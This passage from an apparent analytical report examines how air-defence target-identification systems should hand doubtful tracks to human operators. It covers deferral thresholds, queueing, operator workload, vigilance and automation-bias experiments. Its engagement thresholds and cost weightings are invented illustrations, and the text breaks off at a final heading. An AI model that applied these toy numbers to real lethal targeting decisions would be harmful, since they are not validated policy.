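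DeCCaF applies the limits only when it assigns cases, so a supervisor can change them without retraining when somebody goes off shift. Alves and colleagues also advise against Mozannar and Sontag's method of training the classifier and the deferral rule together, which can leave the classifier weakest on the cases that people will handle. If those people become unavailable, the classifier has to decide those cases itself. A crew may fall behind in a raid, which is a strong reason to train its classifier on all cases.

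Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat an earlier method for sharing cases among several experts in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. In every scenario the classifier and each analyst took roughly a tenth of the cases, so the experiment tested who should get which cases, not how many. DeCCaF also doesn't track time within a batch. The researchers found no significant gain from running the solver for longer than 60 seconds, which is quick enough for a daily target list. A minute would take up half of a two-minute deadline, but the solver should need much less time for a handful of tracks.

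DeCCaF takes each person's limit as given. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for human review of AI output where errors have very serious consequences, suggests finding the limit from work records. Managers would plot daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and keep the load below the level at which errors start to rise. They would also occasionally plant known errors to check that reviewers still catch them. Such a limit protects the reviewer but doesn't reduce the backlog, because work above the limit has to wait. Zhang and colleagues' fatigue-aware rule also limits how many cases a person gets in a session, but it doesn't account for how long a new case would wait.

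### The narrowing handoff band

The queue example can be used to update the penalty for each human review in the cost example. Suppose a late case causes an average loss of 10, the same as holding fire on an object that is 50% likely to be hostile. At 1.15 handoffs a minute, each extra case adds about 0.6 late cases, so the penalty for a review rises by 6, from 2 to 8, even though the operator is busy less than 60% of the time.

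A review penalty of 8 raises the lower threshold from 0.10 to 0.40 (8/20) and lowers the upper one from 0.98 to 0.92 (1 − 8/100). The system then holds fire without review on objects that are 10% to 40% likely to be hostile, and attacks without review those that are 92% to 98% likely to be. At 92%, eight attacks in 100 would be mistaken. An operator would review an object that is 95% likely to be hostile when the workload is low, but the system would attack the same object without review when the workload is high.

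In approval mode, only the lower threshold can move. A commander could apply the same restriction to a system that may fire automatically by fixing the upper threshold at 0.98 and raising only the lower ("hold") threshold. The lower threshold then has to rise further to relieve the operators as much as moving both would. The table compares the two policies for 880 objects spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.98, all of which an operator would review at a price of 2.

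| Policy | Handoff band | Reviewed | Threats missed without review | Mistaken engagements without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges move | 0.40–0.92 | 520 | 75 | 3 |
| Only the hold edge moves | 0.46–0.98 | 520 | 101 | 0 |

Compared with moving both edges, moving only the hold edge avoids three mistaken engagements but misses 26 more threats, or nearly nine for each mistaken engagement avoided. Under the invented weighting, one mistaken engagement is as bad as five missed threats, so moving both edges is better. A commander protecting a city from missiles might agree, but one defending an empty stretch of coast near an airliner route might give mistaken engagements enough weight to prefer moving only the hold edge.

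However, this result depends on the confidence scores being exactly right. If they are, 95% of the objects scored between 0.92 and 0.98 should be hostile on average. If the true figure were 91%, moving only the hold edge would be the better policy under the invented costs. Testing could easily miss a difference that small, and a large attack could produce one by changing the traffic. So even a commander who accepts those costs has good reason to keep the upper edge fixed.

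Holding fire more often can always shorten the queue, unless the commander limits missed threats. With a firm limit on the risk that the system may take on its own, some cases have to go to a person. Wang and Rachev proved that if those cases arrive faster than the team can handle them in the long run, either the queue grows without bound or the system breaks the limit. Suppose ten tracks appear each minute and three of them need a person under the commander's limits. An operator who handles two a minute will fall behind however engineers adjust the thresholds. The force has to add operators, improve the classifier or accept more risk.

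Wang and Rachev also considered a classifier that becomes less reliable, for example because the traffic has changed. The system should then hand off more cases if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. A large attack with unfamiliar weapons would both lengthen the queue and make the classifier less reliable, pushing the thresholds in opposite directions. A rule that reacts only to the backlog would leave more decisions to the classifier just as it was becoming less reliable.

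Taking cases away from operators may also save less time than it seems to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and also has to repair the errors it misses. AI reduces the team's load only if review and repair together take less time than doing the work by hand. In air defence, a track the classifier wrongly cleared may come back a minute later as a more urgent case. If this happens often, narrowing the band only postpones the work.

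### Do these results carry over to targets?

Saketos and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right, as do Lykouris and Weng. Wang and Rachev include no penalty for human error. The band narrows much faster when reviewers can make mistakes. For the operator who misjudges one object in five, adding 6 to the price, as before, shrinks the band from 0.58–0.94 to 0.75–0.87. If operators also make more mistakes when they hurry, it shrinks further. DeCCaF allows for fallible reviewers, but all four studies used simulated reviewers, so none shows how real people behave when a queue builds up.

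The harm from waiting also builds up differently for targets. In the question-answering study, each case incurs the same small penalty for every round it waits, and a late answer is as good as an early one. On a social media platform, a harmful post does a little more damage in each period until somebody removes it. With a target, a delay may do no harm for two minutes and then make the answer worthless. A track with ten seconds left is not worth handing off, however uncertain the classifier is, while one with ten minutes left can wait behind several others. A deferral rule for targets would therefore have to compare the expected wait with the time left for each track, as well as count the cases in the queue.

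Moderators can also restore a post that the software removed by mistake, and a bank can usually apologise to a customer whom its fraud checks wrongly turned away. In target identification, an operator can overrule a decision to hold fire while there is still time to act, but nobody can undo a hit on an airliner. BACID's approach, in which the software makes a provisional decision and a person corrects it later, therefore suits the hold edge much better than the upper edge.

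The largest difference is that an enemy can influence which cases arrive. Saketos and colleagues, and Wang and Rachev, assume that cases arrive at random, whatever the system does. BACID's guarantee covers arrival rates that change over time, but not an opponent who reacts to the state of the queue. If thresholds depend on the backlog, anyone who can add ambiguous objects can change how the system treats all the others. If both edges move, a flood of ambiguous objects leads to more attacks without review, including on friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. If only the hold edge moves, the flood lets more real threats through.

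Fixed thresholds don't remove this weakness, because the same flood would fill the queue and make cases expire. A commander can limit the damage by deciding in advance how far each threshold may move and by requiring a person to authorise any increase in automatic firing. That person would have to be someone who isn't working through the queue, because the crew is already behind and this would add another decision.

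## How much can one operator handle before performance falls?

Experiments with people supervising drones or searching for targets contradict the queueing calculations' assumptions that an operator works at a constant speed, makes a fixed share of mistakes and starts each case as soon as the last one ends. In one experiment, participants lost far more time by failing to notice that a drone needed attention than by being busy with another.

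### Three sources of delay

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, started from a formula that uses neglect time and interaction time to estimate how many machines one person can look after. Neglect time is how long a machine can run by itself before its performance drops too low. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance.

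**capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

If each drone can fly for ten minutes before it needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle 11 drones, because the operator can attend to the other ten while the first one flies.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count three waits instead. The interaction wait is the time the operator takes to understand the problem, decide and send a command, and the original formula already includes it as interaction time. The queueing wait is the time a drone spends waiting while the operator deals with another one. The awareness wait runs from the moment a drone needs help until the operator notices. Its cause is a loss of situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The revised formula is:

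**capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing wait + awareness wait) + 1**

One extra minute of waiting per problem would cut the capacity in the example from 11 to 6.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine were officers or officer trainees. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. The software had four versions, ranging from a plain table of times to a veto mode, and three people used each version.

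Waits caused by loss of awareness averaged 264 seconds, interaction waits 82 seconds and queueing waits 35 seconds. Loss of awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest fall, 36%, was in veto mode, where operators still had to reroute drones and still overlooked some that needed it.

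These percentages were calculated, not observed, because every participant supervised four drones and the number never varied. The formula treats the drones as identical and independent, and Cummings and Mitchell present its results as upper limits, not predictions. With three people per version, one unusually slow participant could have changed a figure considerably.

The awareness wait is also hard to measure. The researchers counted it whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This would include time when the operator had noticed the problem and was thinking about it, and miss time when the operator was busy with one drone and unaware that another needed help. The researchers also couldn't separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction wait, because mouse clicks show when an operator opens a drone's display but not when the operator has understood it.

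The capacity formula is better suited to tracks that an operator has to keep revisiting than to cases that need a single answer. The breakdown of the delay is more widely useful. Queueing accounted for less than a tenth of the waiting in this experiment, so a staffing plan based only on the queue would have left out most of the delay. A target identification system can shorten the awareness wait by sounding an alert at each handoff, but that alert doesn't help when a track the classifier has already labelled friendly starts to behave oddly.

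### Where the 70% limit comes from

Planners often quote a limit of about 70% utilisation, beyond which an operator's performance is supposed to fall. Cummings and Mitchell repeat it and cite, among others, a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain. In that study, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people can become overloaded, but it tested only three numbers of missiles, which is weak support for a precise limit.

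The figure dates back to earlier work on air traffic control. In 1978 Schmidt combined a queueing model with handling times from simulations and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Delays in a queue rise this way even if the operator never gets tired or flustered. In the simple queue with 30-second cases, the average time from handoff to answer rises smoothly from 86 seconds at 65% utilisation to 120 seconds at 75%. Schmidt's result is about delay, while Cummings and Guerlain's is about how well people perform, so the fact that both came out near 70% doesn't show that something changes in the operator at that point.

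Utilisation is also a narrow measure of how loaded someone is. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, notes that mental workload "has resisted precise definition". Some researchers use the term for the demands of the task, some for the effort a person makes and others for the resulting performance. Utilisation measures only time spent working, so an hour of easy cases gives the same figure as an hour of baffling ones. An operator who has overlooked a problem counts as idle, so a loss of awareness can lower utilisation while lengthening the delay.

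The 70% figure is a reasonable rough ceiling for sustained work without tight deadlines, but it is too high for many air-defence tasks. With 30-second cases and a two-minute deadline, an operator at 70% utilisation would give about 30% of answers late, even if the workload did not impair their judgement.

A second 70% figure, easily confused with this one, concerns the machine's reliability. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) cites a review in which Wickens and Dixon found that an aid tends to be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time.

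### Surges and quiet periods

Average utilisation can be low even when most cases in a watch arrive while the operator is overloaded. Suppose an operator who needs 30 seconds per case gets ten cases in 50 quiet minutes and then 30 in a ten-minute raid. The 40 cases take 20 minutes of a 60-minute watch, so average utilisation is 33%. But the raid brings three-quarters of the cases and 15 minutes of work in ten minutes, so utilisation during it is 150%. From about three minutes into the raid, every new case misses a two-minute deadline, and ten cases are still waiting when the raid ends.

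The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. To prevent surges in workload, one version of the software predicted when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, queueing waits were significantly longer with this version than with veto mode. Most of the waiting built up in a few long queues late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. Participants had spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule and had lost track of the drones, which left them less ready for the surge.

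In the raid example, the operator is busy for only 10% of the first 50 minutes. This is also a problem, because people watching for rare events can miss more of them as time passes. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 vigilance experiments, prompted by concern about wartime radar operators, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

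People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even during a short watch. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Later experiments confirmed the effect and found that much of it arose because people wanted more evidence before saying yes when targets were rare. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. Shorter watches may limit the decline that Mackworth found, but they don't address the misses caused by rarity.

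A military simulation produced a similar pattern in missions that lasted only five minutes. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had participants answer radio messages that used their call sign and ignore the rest. Participants answered 87% of their calls when 16 of the 20 messages were for them, but 65% when only four were. Part of the gap may be habit, since anyone who answered every message would have done well when most were for them.

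A deferral rule removes most of the harmless traffic, so real threats make up a larger share of what the operator sees. But errors would be rare in the random check on high-confidence cases. If two in 100 of those cases are wrong, reviewers may miss many of the errors because they are about as rare as the tools in the baggage study. The check would then underestimate the classifier's error rate. Planting known errors, which *Flow-by-Flow* suggests as a test of reviewers, would also make errors in the sample more common.

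### More screens and a second task

Giving an operator more to search can change effort, misses and false alarms by very different amounts. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2009), Carretta, Patzek and colleagues asked 18 Air Force employees to search one, two or four simulated drone videos at once. Each five-minute video showed 250 vehicles, including ten targets.

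| Videos at once | Targets found | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 11 |
| 2 | 96.0% | 23 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 56 |

Participants' workload ratings rose fivefold, while detection fell by less than seven percentage points. They seem to have kept up their performance by working harder, an effort they may not sustain through a long shift. A force that tracks only hits and misses could be late to notice that its operators are near their limit.

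The targets in that experiment were easy to see. An earlier experiment by Carretta and colleagues used real footage and found a detection rate of about 75% however many videos people watched. False alarms rose from 1.4 to 4.8 on average as the number of videos went from one to four. The rate per minute of video fell slightly, but whoever receives the reports would still have more than three times as many false ones to deal with.

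Automatic cueing, which drew corner marks around likely targets, did not help. People found 95.2% of the targets without it, 94.6% with a version that marked six in ten targets and 94.4% with one that marked nine in ten. They had little room to improve, and they still had to scan every screen to see the marks.

Chen and Terrence tested cueing under heavier load. They put 24 students in a simulated armoured vehicle. Each had to find hostile soldiers, operate a robot and answer spoken questions at the same time. Alerts on the screen and through a vibrating belt gave the direction of possible targets. For half the students, the alerts covered all ten hostile targets but included eight false alarms. For the other half, the alerts included no false alarms but missed eight of the ten targets. Both systems were right in 60% of cases. The table shows the share of hostile targets found.

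| Robot task | Alerts prone to false alarms | Alerts prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching its video | 78% | 61% |
| Supervising it and examining its images | 55% | 53% |
| Driving it | 64% | 50% |

Students found significantly more targets when they only had to watch the robot's video than when they had a harder robot task. When the alerts were prone to false alarms, students missed between a fifth and almost half of the targets, even though an alert had flagged every one.

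Which kind of alert worked better depended on the person. Students who rated themselves as poor at controlling their attention did better with alerts that gave false alarms than with alerts that missed targets. They tended to follow the alerts, which worked well when the alerts covered every target and badly when they covered only two. Students who rated their attention control highly did better with the alerts that missed targets. They apparently searched for targets on their own, but when false alarms were common they also ignored some correct alerts.

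Splitting 24 people by alert type and by self-rating leaves only about six in each group, so the pattern needs to be tested with more people. If it holds, no single alert threshold will suit a whole crew. The pattern could also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether false alarms or misses do more harm.

Automation can also take up operators' time because they check its output. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarised a series of US Air Force experiments on supervising several drones. In the first, people replanned routes for one drone or three. They took longer when the software did more of the work, because they had to verify its imperfect suggestions. In later experiments, operators assigned jobs to drones and then planned the routes. They were faster when the two steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was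 highly automated. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that operators in the mixed condition lost track of what the software was doing and what they still had to do themselves.

### Automation that switches on when it is needed

Adaptive automation changes how much the software does according to the situation or the operator's state. In principle, it could keep people involved during quiet periods and reduce their workload when demand surges. The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which 16 young adults handled a drone and a ground vehicle at the same time. In each five-minute mission, they identified 20 targets, replanned the ground vehicle's route, answered the radio and watched for unit symbols that moved on the map.

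In a preliminary experiment, 16 other people watched for movements on the map. When no other display was flashing, they noticed 42% of the movements in missions with ten targets and 28% in missions with 20. When a movement coincided with a flashing status bar, they noticed about 13%.

In the main experiment, participants did some missions unaided. In others, automatic target recognition came on halfway through for everyone. In the adaptive missions, it came on then only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements.

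| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map movements noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating | 43 | 33 | 24 |

The first two rows cover the second half of each mission. Target recognition clearly helped. The difference between fixed and adaptive aid was significant for map movements and workload, but not for the questions.

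The 15-point gap is more likely to come from chance or some unnoticed difference between the missions than from the switching rule. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all those with the higher workload, the adaptive aid came on at the same point as the fixed aid. In the other four, participants had done well enough to get no aid. The two versions were therefore almost the same treatment, and leaving out the people who got no aid didn't change the results. The experiment supports giving busy operators a good aid, but it provides little evidence about when to switch it on.

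The Air Force experiments tested the timing more directly. Ruff and Calhoun report that people performed better on an image analysis task when its level of automation changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. In the first version, the level went up more often than it came down. Higher automation helped people perform better, which, according to Ruff and Calhoun, made it harder to meet the criteria for lowering the level. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall, and people still performed better with adaptive automation.

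Another experiment, with 24 people, compared changes triggered by performance with changes at set times. The two groups did about equally well, although the performance-triggered system changed level significantly more often. A study this small could miss a modest difference. Still, the result raises the possibility that earlier gains came from the changes themselves, perhaps because they kept people alert, rather than from good timing.

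In another comparison, some operators chose the level of automation themselves, while software adjusted it for others. Those who chose were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes but slightly slower at image analysis, perhaps because managing the automation took time. More extraverted participants tended to pick veto mode and less extraverted ones approval mode, so a system that lets each operator choose could end up with different degrees of human control at neighbouring consoles.

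### Voluntary and imposed changes

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, examined who should make the change. It tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on four simultaneous cockpit-like tasks: tracking a moving circle, watching warning lights, managing fuel and answering the radio. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It offered to automate a task when the estimate was too high and to give one back when the estimate was too low. These transfers, which the study calls "handoffs", move a whole task between pilot and software rather than a single case.

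Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other two, the software imposed transfers. One session of each kind had a "transparent" display, with a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a transfer. The automation performed each task at about 80–85% of a perfect score.

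Voluntary transfers improved the pilots' understanding of the situation. When the researchers paused the simulation to ask questions, the average comprehension score was 0.84 with voluntary transfers and 0.64 with imposed ones. Part of this gain may come from pilots remembering their own actions, because one sample question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and a pilot who has just pressed the switch will find that easy. Scores for perceiving the current state of the displays were lower with voluntary transfers (0.56) than with imposed ones (0.64). The type of transfer had no significant overall effect on workload.

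Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary transfers improved trust, but the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed. The clearest difference was that pilots spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. The researchers interpret this as a sign of trust, but with an aid that still makes mistakes, it could equally mean that pilots were checking too little.

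The findings on transparency are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel raised workload and made pilots worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and predicting what would happen next, but the averages they report show the opposite. The study reverses the sign of some scores so that higher always means more workload. With the original signs restored, multitasking efficiency was about 0.63 without the panel and 0.80 with it, and the monitoring score rose from 65 to 67. The prediction score, which is not reversed, rose from 0.29 to 0.63. Only comprehension was lower with the panel, at 0.70 against 0.78, and the pilots' own workload ratings were almost identical.

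Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong. Until the researchers resolve this, their advice to hide the software's reasoning by default has weak support. The finding on voluntary transfers and comprehension does agree with the table.

### Does adapting help in a surge?

None of these studies tested a sudden raid, but their methods show why adaptive automation could respond too late to one. A trigger based on performance activates only after the operator has started to do badly. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the software needed four map movements and about two and a half minutes to decide whether to turn on the automation. By then, a case with a two-minute deadline would have expired. The software in the Army study could anticipate events five seconds ahead only because the researchers had scripted the session. In air defence, the number of incoming tracks or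 the length of the queue would give an earlier warning than the operator's mistakes.

The operator also needs time to adjust whenever the aid comes on or goes off. Suppose each adjustment takes 20 seconds and the aid saves ten seconds per case. If cases arrive at 1.5 a minute, the aid saves 15 seconds a minute, so it has to stay on for 160 seconds to make up the 40 seconds lost in switching on and off. In a ten-minute raid, an aid that comes on once at the start saves much more time than it takes, but one that switches every two minutes makes the operator slower. The Air Force rule that made it easy to return work to the operator suits normal duty, but in a raid it could return the work during a brief lull.

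Letting the operator choose when the software takes over tasks adds a decision when the operator has least time for one, while a takeover the operator did not choose may leave them unsure what the software is doing. A crew could avoid some of these problems by agreeing before a raid which tasks the software will take over and at what number of tracks. The operator would still have consented, but would not have to answer a prompt while tracks were waiting.

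It also matters which task is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues automated target identification, which made sense because their participants had several other jobs. But in a system that hands doubtful tracks to an operator, automating that judgement would remove the reason for the handoff. The students in Chen and Terrence's study found more targets when their second task was lighter, so it would be better to relieve the operator of radio traffic, sensor steering and record-keeping first.

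## Do operators check the machine's answer or simply approve it?

Relieving operators of radio traffic and record-keeping gives them more time to check the system's labels, but they may still approve a label without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors it leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on an airliner the system has labelled hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks an attacker the system has labelled friendly. Patriot crews' trust in their system is a well-known military example. But accidents can't show how common either error is, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

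Time pressure could increase both errors. In the earlier example, an operator needed 40 seconds to judge a track. With 15 seconds left, the operator can read the label but can't review the evidence behind it. An operator busy with flagged tracks also has no time to look at the others. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that time limits and stress can reduce automation bias as well as worsen it.

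### The harm from wrong advice

A machine's errors do more harm when it recommends an answer than when it only displays information, at least if it is usually right. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which friendly units should attack which enemy targets, using software that was right in either 60% or 80% of cases. Some versions recommended a choice, while another only organised the relevant information. Reliable help made people faster. When the 80% software was wrong, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised information. With the 60% software, errors did harm with both kinds of help.

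Automation errors also affect experienced professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, tested controllers on detecting aircraft on conflicting courses. Reliable automation helped them find conflicts better and sooner, but imperfect automation significantly worsened their performance. They tended to do worse with software that missed conflicts than with software that gave false alarms, though that difference may have been due to chance. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports that participants in another air traffic task were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

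Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided operators are right on 80% of cases, and that an aid raises this to 95% when it is right and lowers it to 50% when it is wrong. If the aid is right nine times in ten, operators' overall accuracy rises to 90.5%. If it is right six times in ten, their accuracy falls to 77%, and they would do better without it. The aid improves accuracy only if it is right more than about 67% of the time, which is close to the 70% break-even point that Wickens and Dixon found in their review of experiments.

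A more accurate machine can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be safer overall. If one machine is wrong in 10% of cases and people miss 30% of its errors, 3% of cases end in an uncaught error. If another is wrong in 1% of cases and people miss 80% of its errors, the figure is 0.8%. But people then catch 20% of the machine's errors, far fewer than the 70% a planner might assume from tests with the less accurate one.

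### When the machine disagrees with a person's first answer

Experimenters can count how often a machine changes a person's mind by asking for the person's answer before showing the machine's. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, did this with 135 students and 423 online volunteers in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

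The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with half of their answers, whether or not the answers were right. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58% of the time and the online volunteers 67%. The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, so they could have kept about that accuracy by ignoring the robot. Their accuracy fell to 54% in the trials where it disagreed.

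Holbrook and colleagues report a steeper fall for the volunteers, from 65% to 41%. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that people were less likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones, which should have kept accuracy at about 45% or higher unless the volunteers' first answers were better than usual in those trials.

Participants deferred to the machine more often when they were less sure of their first answer. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. If crews behave the same way, a faulty machine would cause more missed threats than mistaken engagements. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed by text, and 68% when an animated humanoid did.

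Participants in the experiment couldn't check the robot's answer because they couldn't see the symbol again. They also received no feedback that could have shown them the robot was guessing. A radar operator can usually review a track's height, speed and course, so the results apply best when that evidence is missing or very poor.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which participants could see the evidence. They taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice images, each person judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Most images came with advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

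Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

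Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence that experience helps. When those with little AI background switched between a right and a wrong answer, they ended up right about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. However, few participants had much expertise, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

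In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the survey respondents about 18%.

These figures probably understate the gap between the cadets and the public. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer, and the cadets were right on 77% of the practice images, compared with 52% for the public. If both groups were as accurate in the experiment as on the practice images, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in roughly 10% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted them, and the public did so in about 35%.

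The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it may not come from military training. The cadets took the survey three years later than the public, and they were more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. The task couldn't reveal errors of omission, in which an operator overlooks something the machine hasn't flagged, because participants had to judge every aircraft.

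### Good advice that people ignore

Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people reject correct AI advice. They report that cadets did so in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, which would make this mistake far more common than following wrong advice. Judging by the numbers of trials, they appear to have counted everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, including people who already agreed with it. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so a 44% rate across all trials means that cadets kept their answer in nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Most of them probably had no reason to change, since cadets were usually right to begin with.

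An Australian experiment provides stronger evidence that people can disregard a machine. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. (2026) had trainee officers play a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each video clip, a person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and the participant decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct or incorrect text label imitating the output of image-recognition software, and others had no label. In the first round, 54 people watched clear video and decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with an incorrect one. The researchers then blurred the clips for another 27 people, and the labels still had no significant effect.

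Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that labels have little influence in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. But participants often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, they made the wrong decision 39% of the time with clear video and 51% with blurred video, mostly by shooting someone holding an unusually shaped camera. Participants might have avoided some of these mistakes if they had paid attention to correct labels.

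However, the analysis averaged the labels' effect across clips, so it could have missed a benefit in the camera clips. The blurred round was also too small to rule out a large effect. For a uniformed person with a rifle, the statistical model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with an incorrect label and about 70% with no label. The difference may be due to chance, or any label may have drawn attention to the person.

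People disregard human advice too. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person, and participants often failed to use good advice from either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, no participant advised by a robot described following it blindly, and several said they distrusted its moral reasoning. This second study is weaker evidence, because people may not know how much advice has influenced them and because a moral dilemma differs from identifying an aircraft.

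Following a machine can also be reasonable. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time and a machine 90%, that their errors are independent, and that hostile and harmless objects are equally common. When the two disagree, the machine is right about 79% of the time, so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should accept its label. If the machine does no better than chance, it is right in 30% of disagreements, and the operator should ignore it. The volunteers in Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment wrongly rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, it made sense to follow it.

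An operator who accepts the machine's label should not necessarily approve an attack. With the invented penalties from the deferral example, firing is worthwhile only if the object is at least 83% likely to be hostile. If the 90%-accurate machine labels the object hostile and the operator disagrees, the object is 79% likely to be hostile, so the operator should hold fire even though the machine is probably right.

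People in these experiments deferred to the machine most often when they had no evidence to look at, and least often when they could watch a video. This suggests that people defer less when they can check the machine's answer, but students and online volunteers did the task with no evidence, while only trainee officers did the video task. None of these experiments tested an experienced air-defence crew. The cadets and trainee officers had also not spent months watching a system give correct answers, and Lyell and Coiera's findings suggest that over-reliance is most likely after such experience.

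### How time pressure changes reliance

People may use software more under time pressure. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions, then changed the timing requirements near the end. Participants used the software significantly more often after the change, but their general strategy did not change significantly. In the large aircraft survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people who received AI advice were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

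Time pressure may also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In the experiment in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected software's advice on which drone to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

Following a machine more often can still improve results if the machine is better than a hurried person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid.

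In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of their two experiments, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. A commander therefore can't assume that hurried operators will do at least as well as a good classifier.

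### What an approval rate can show

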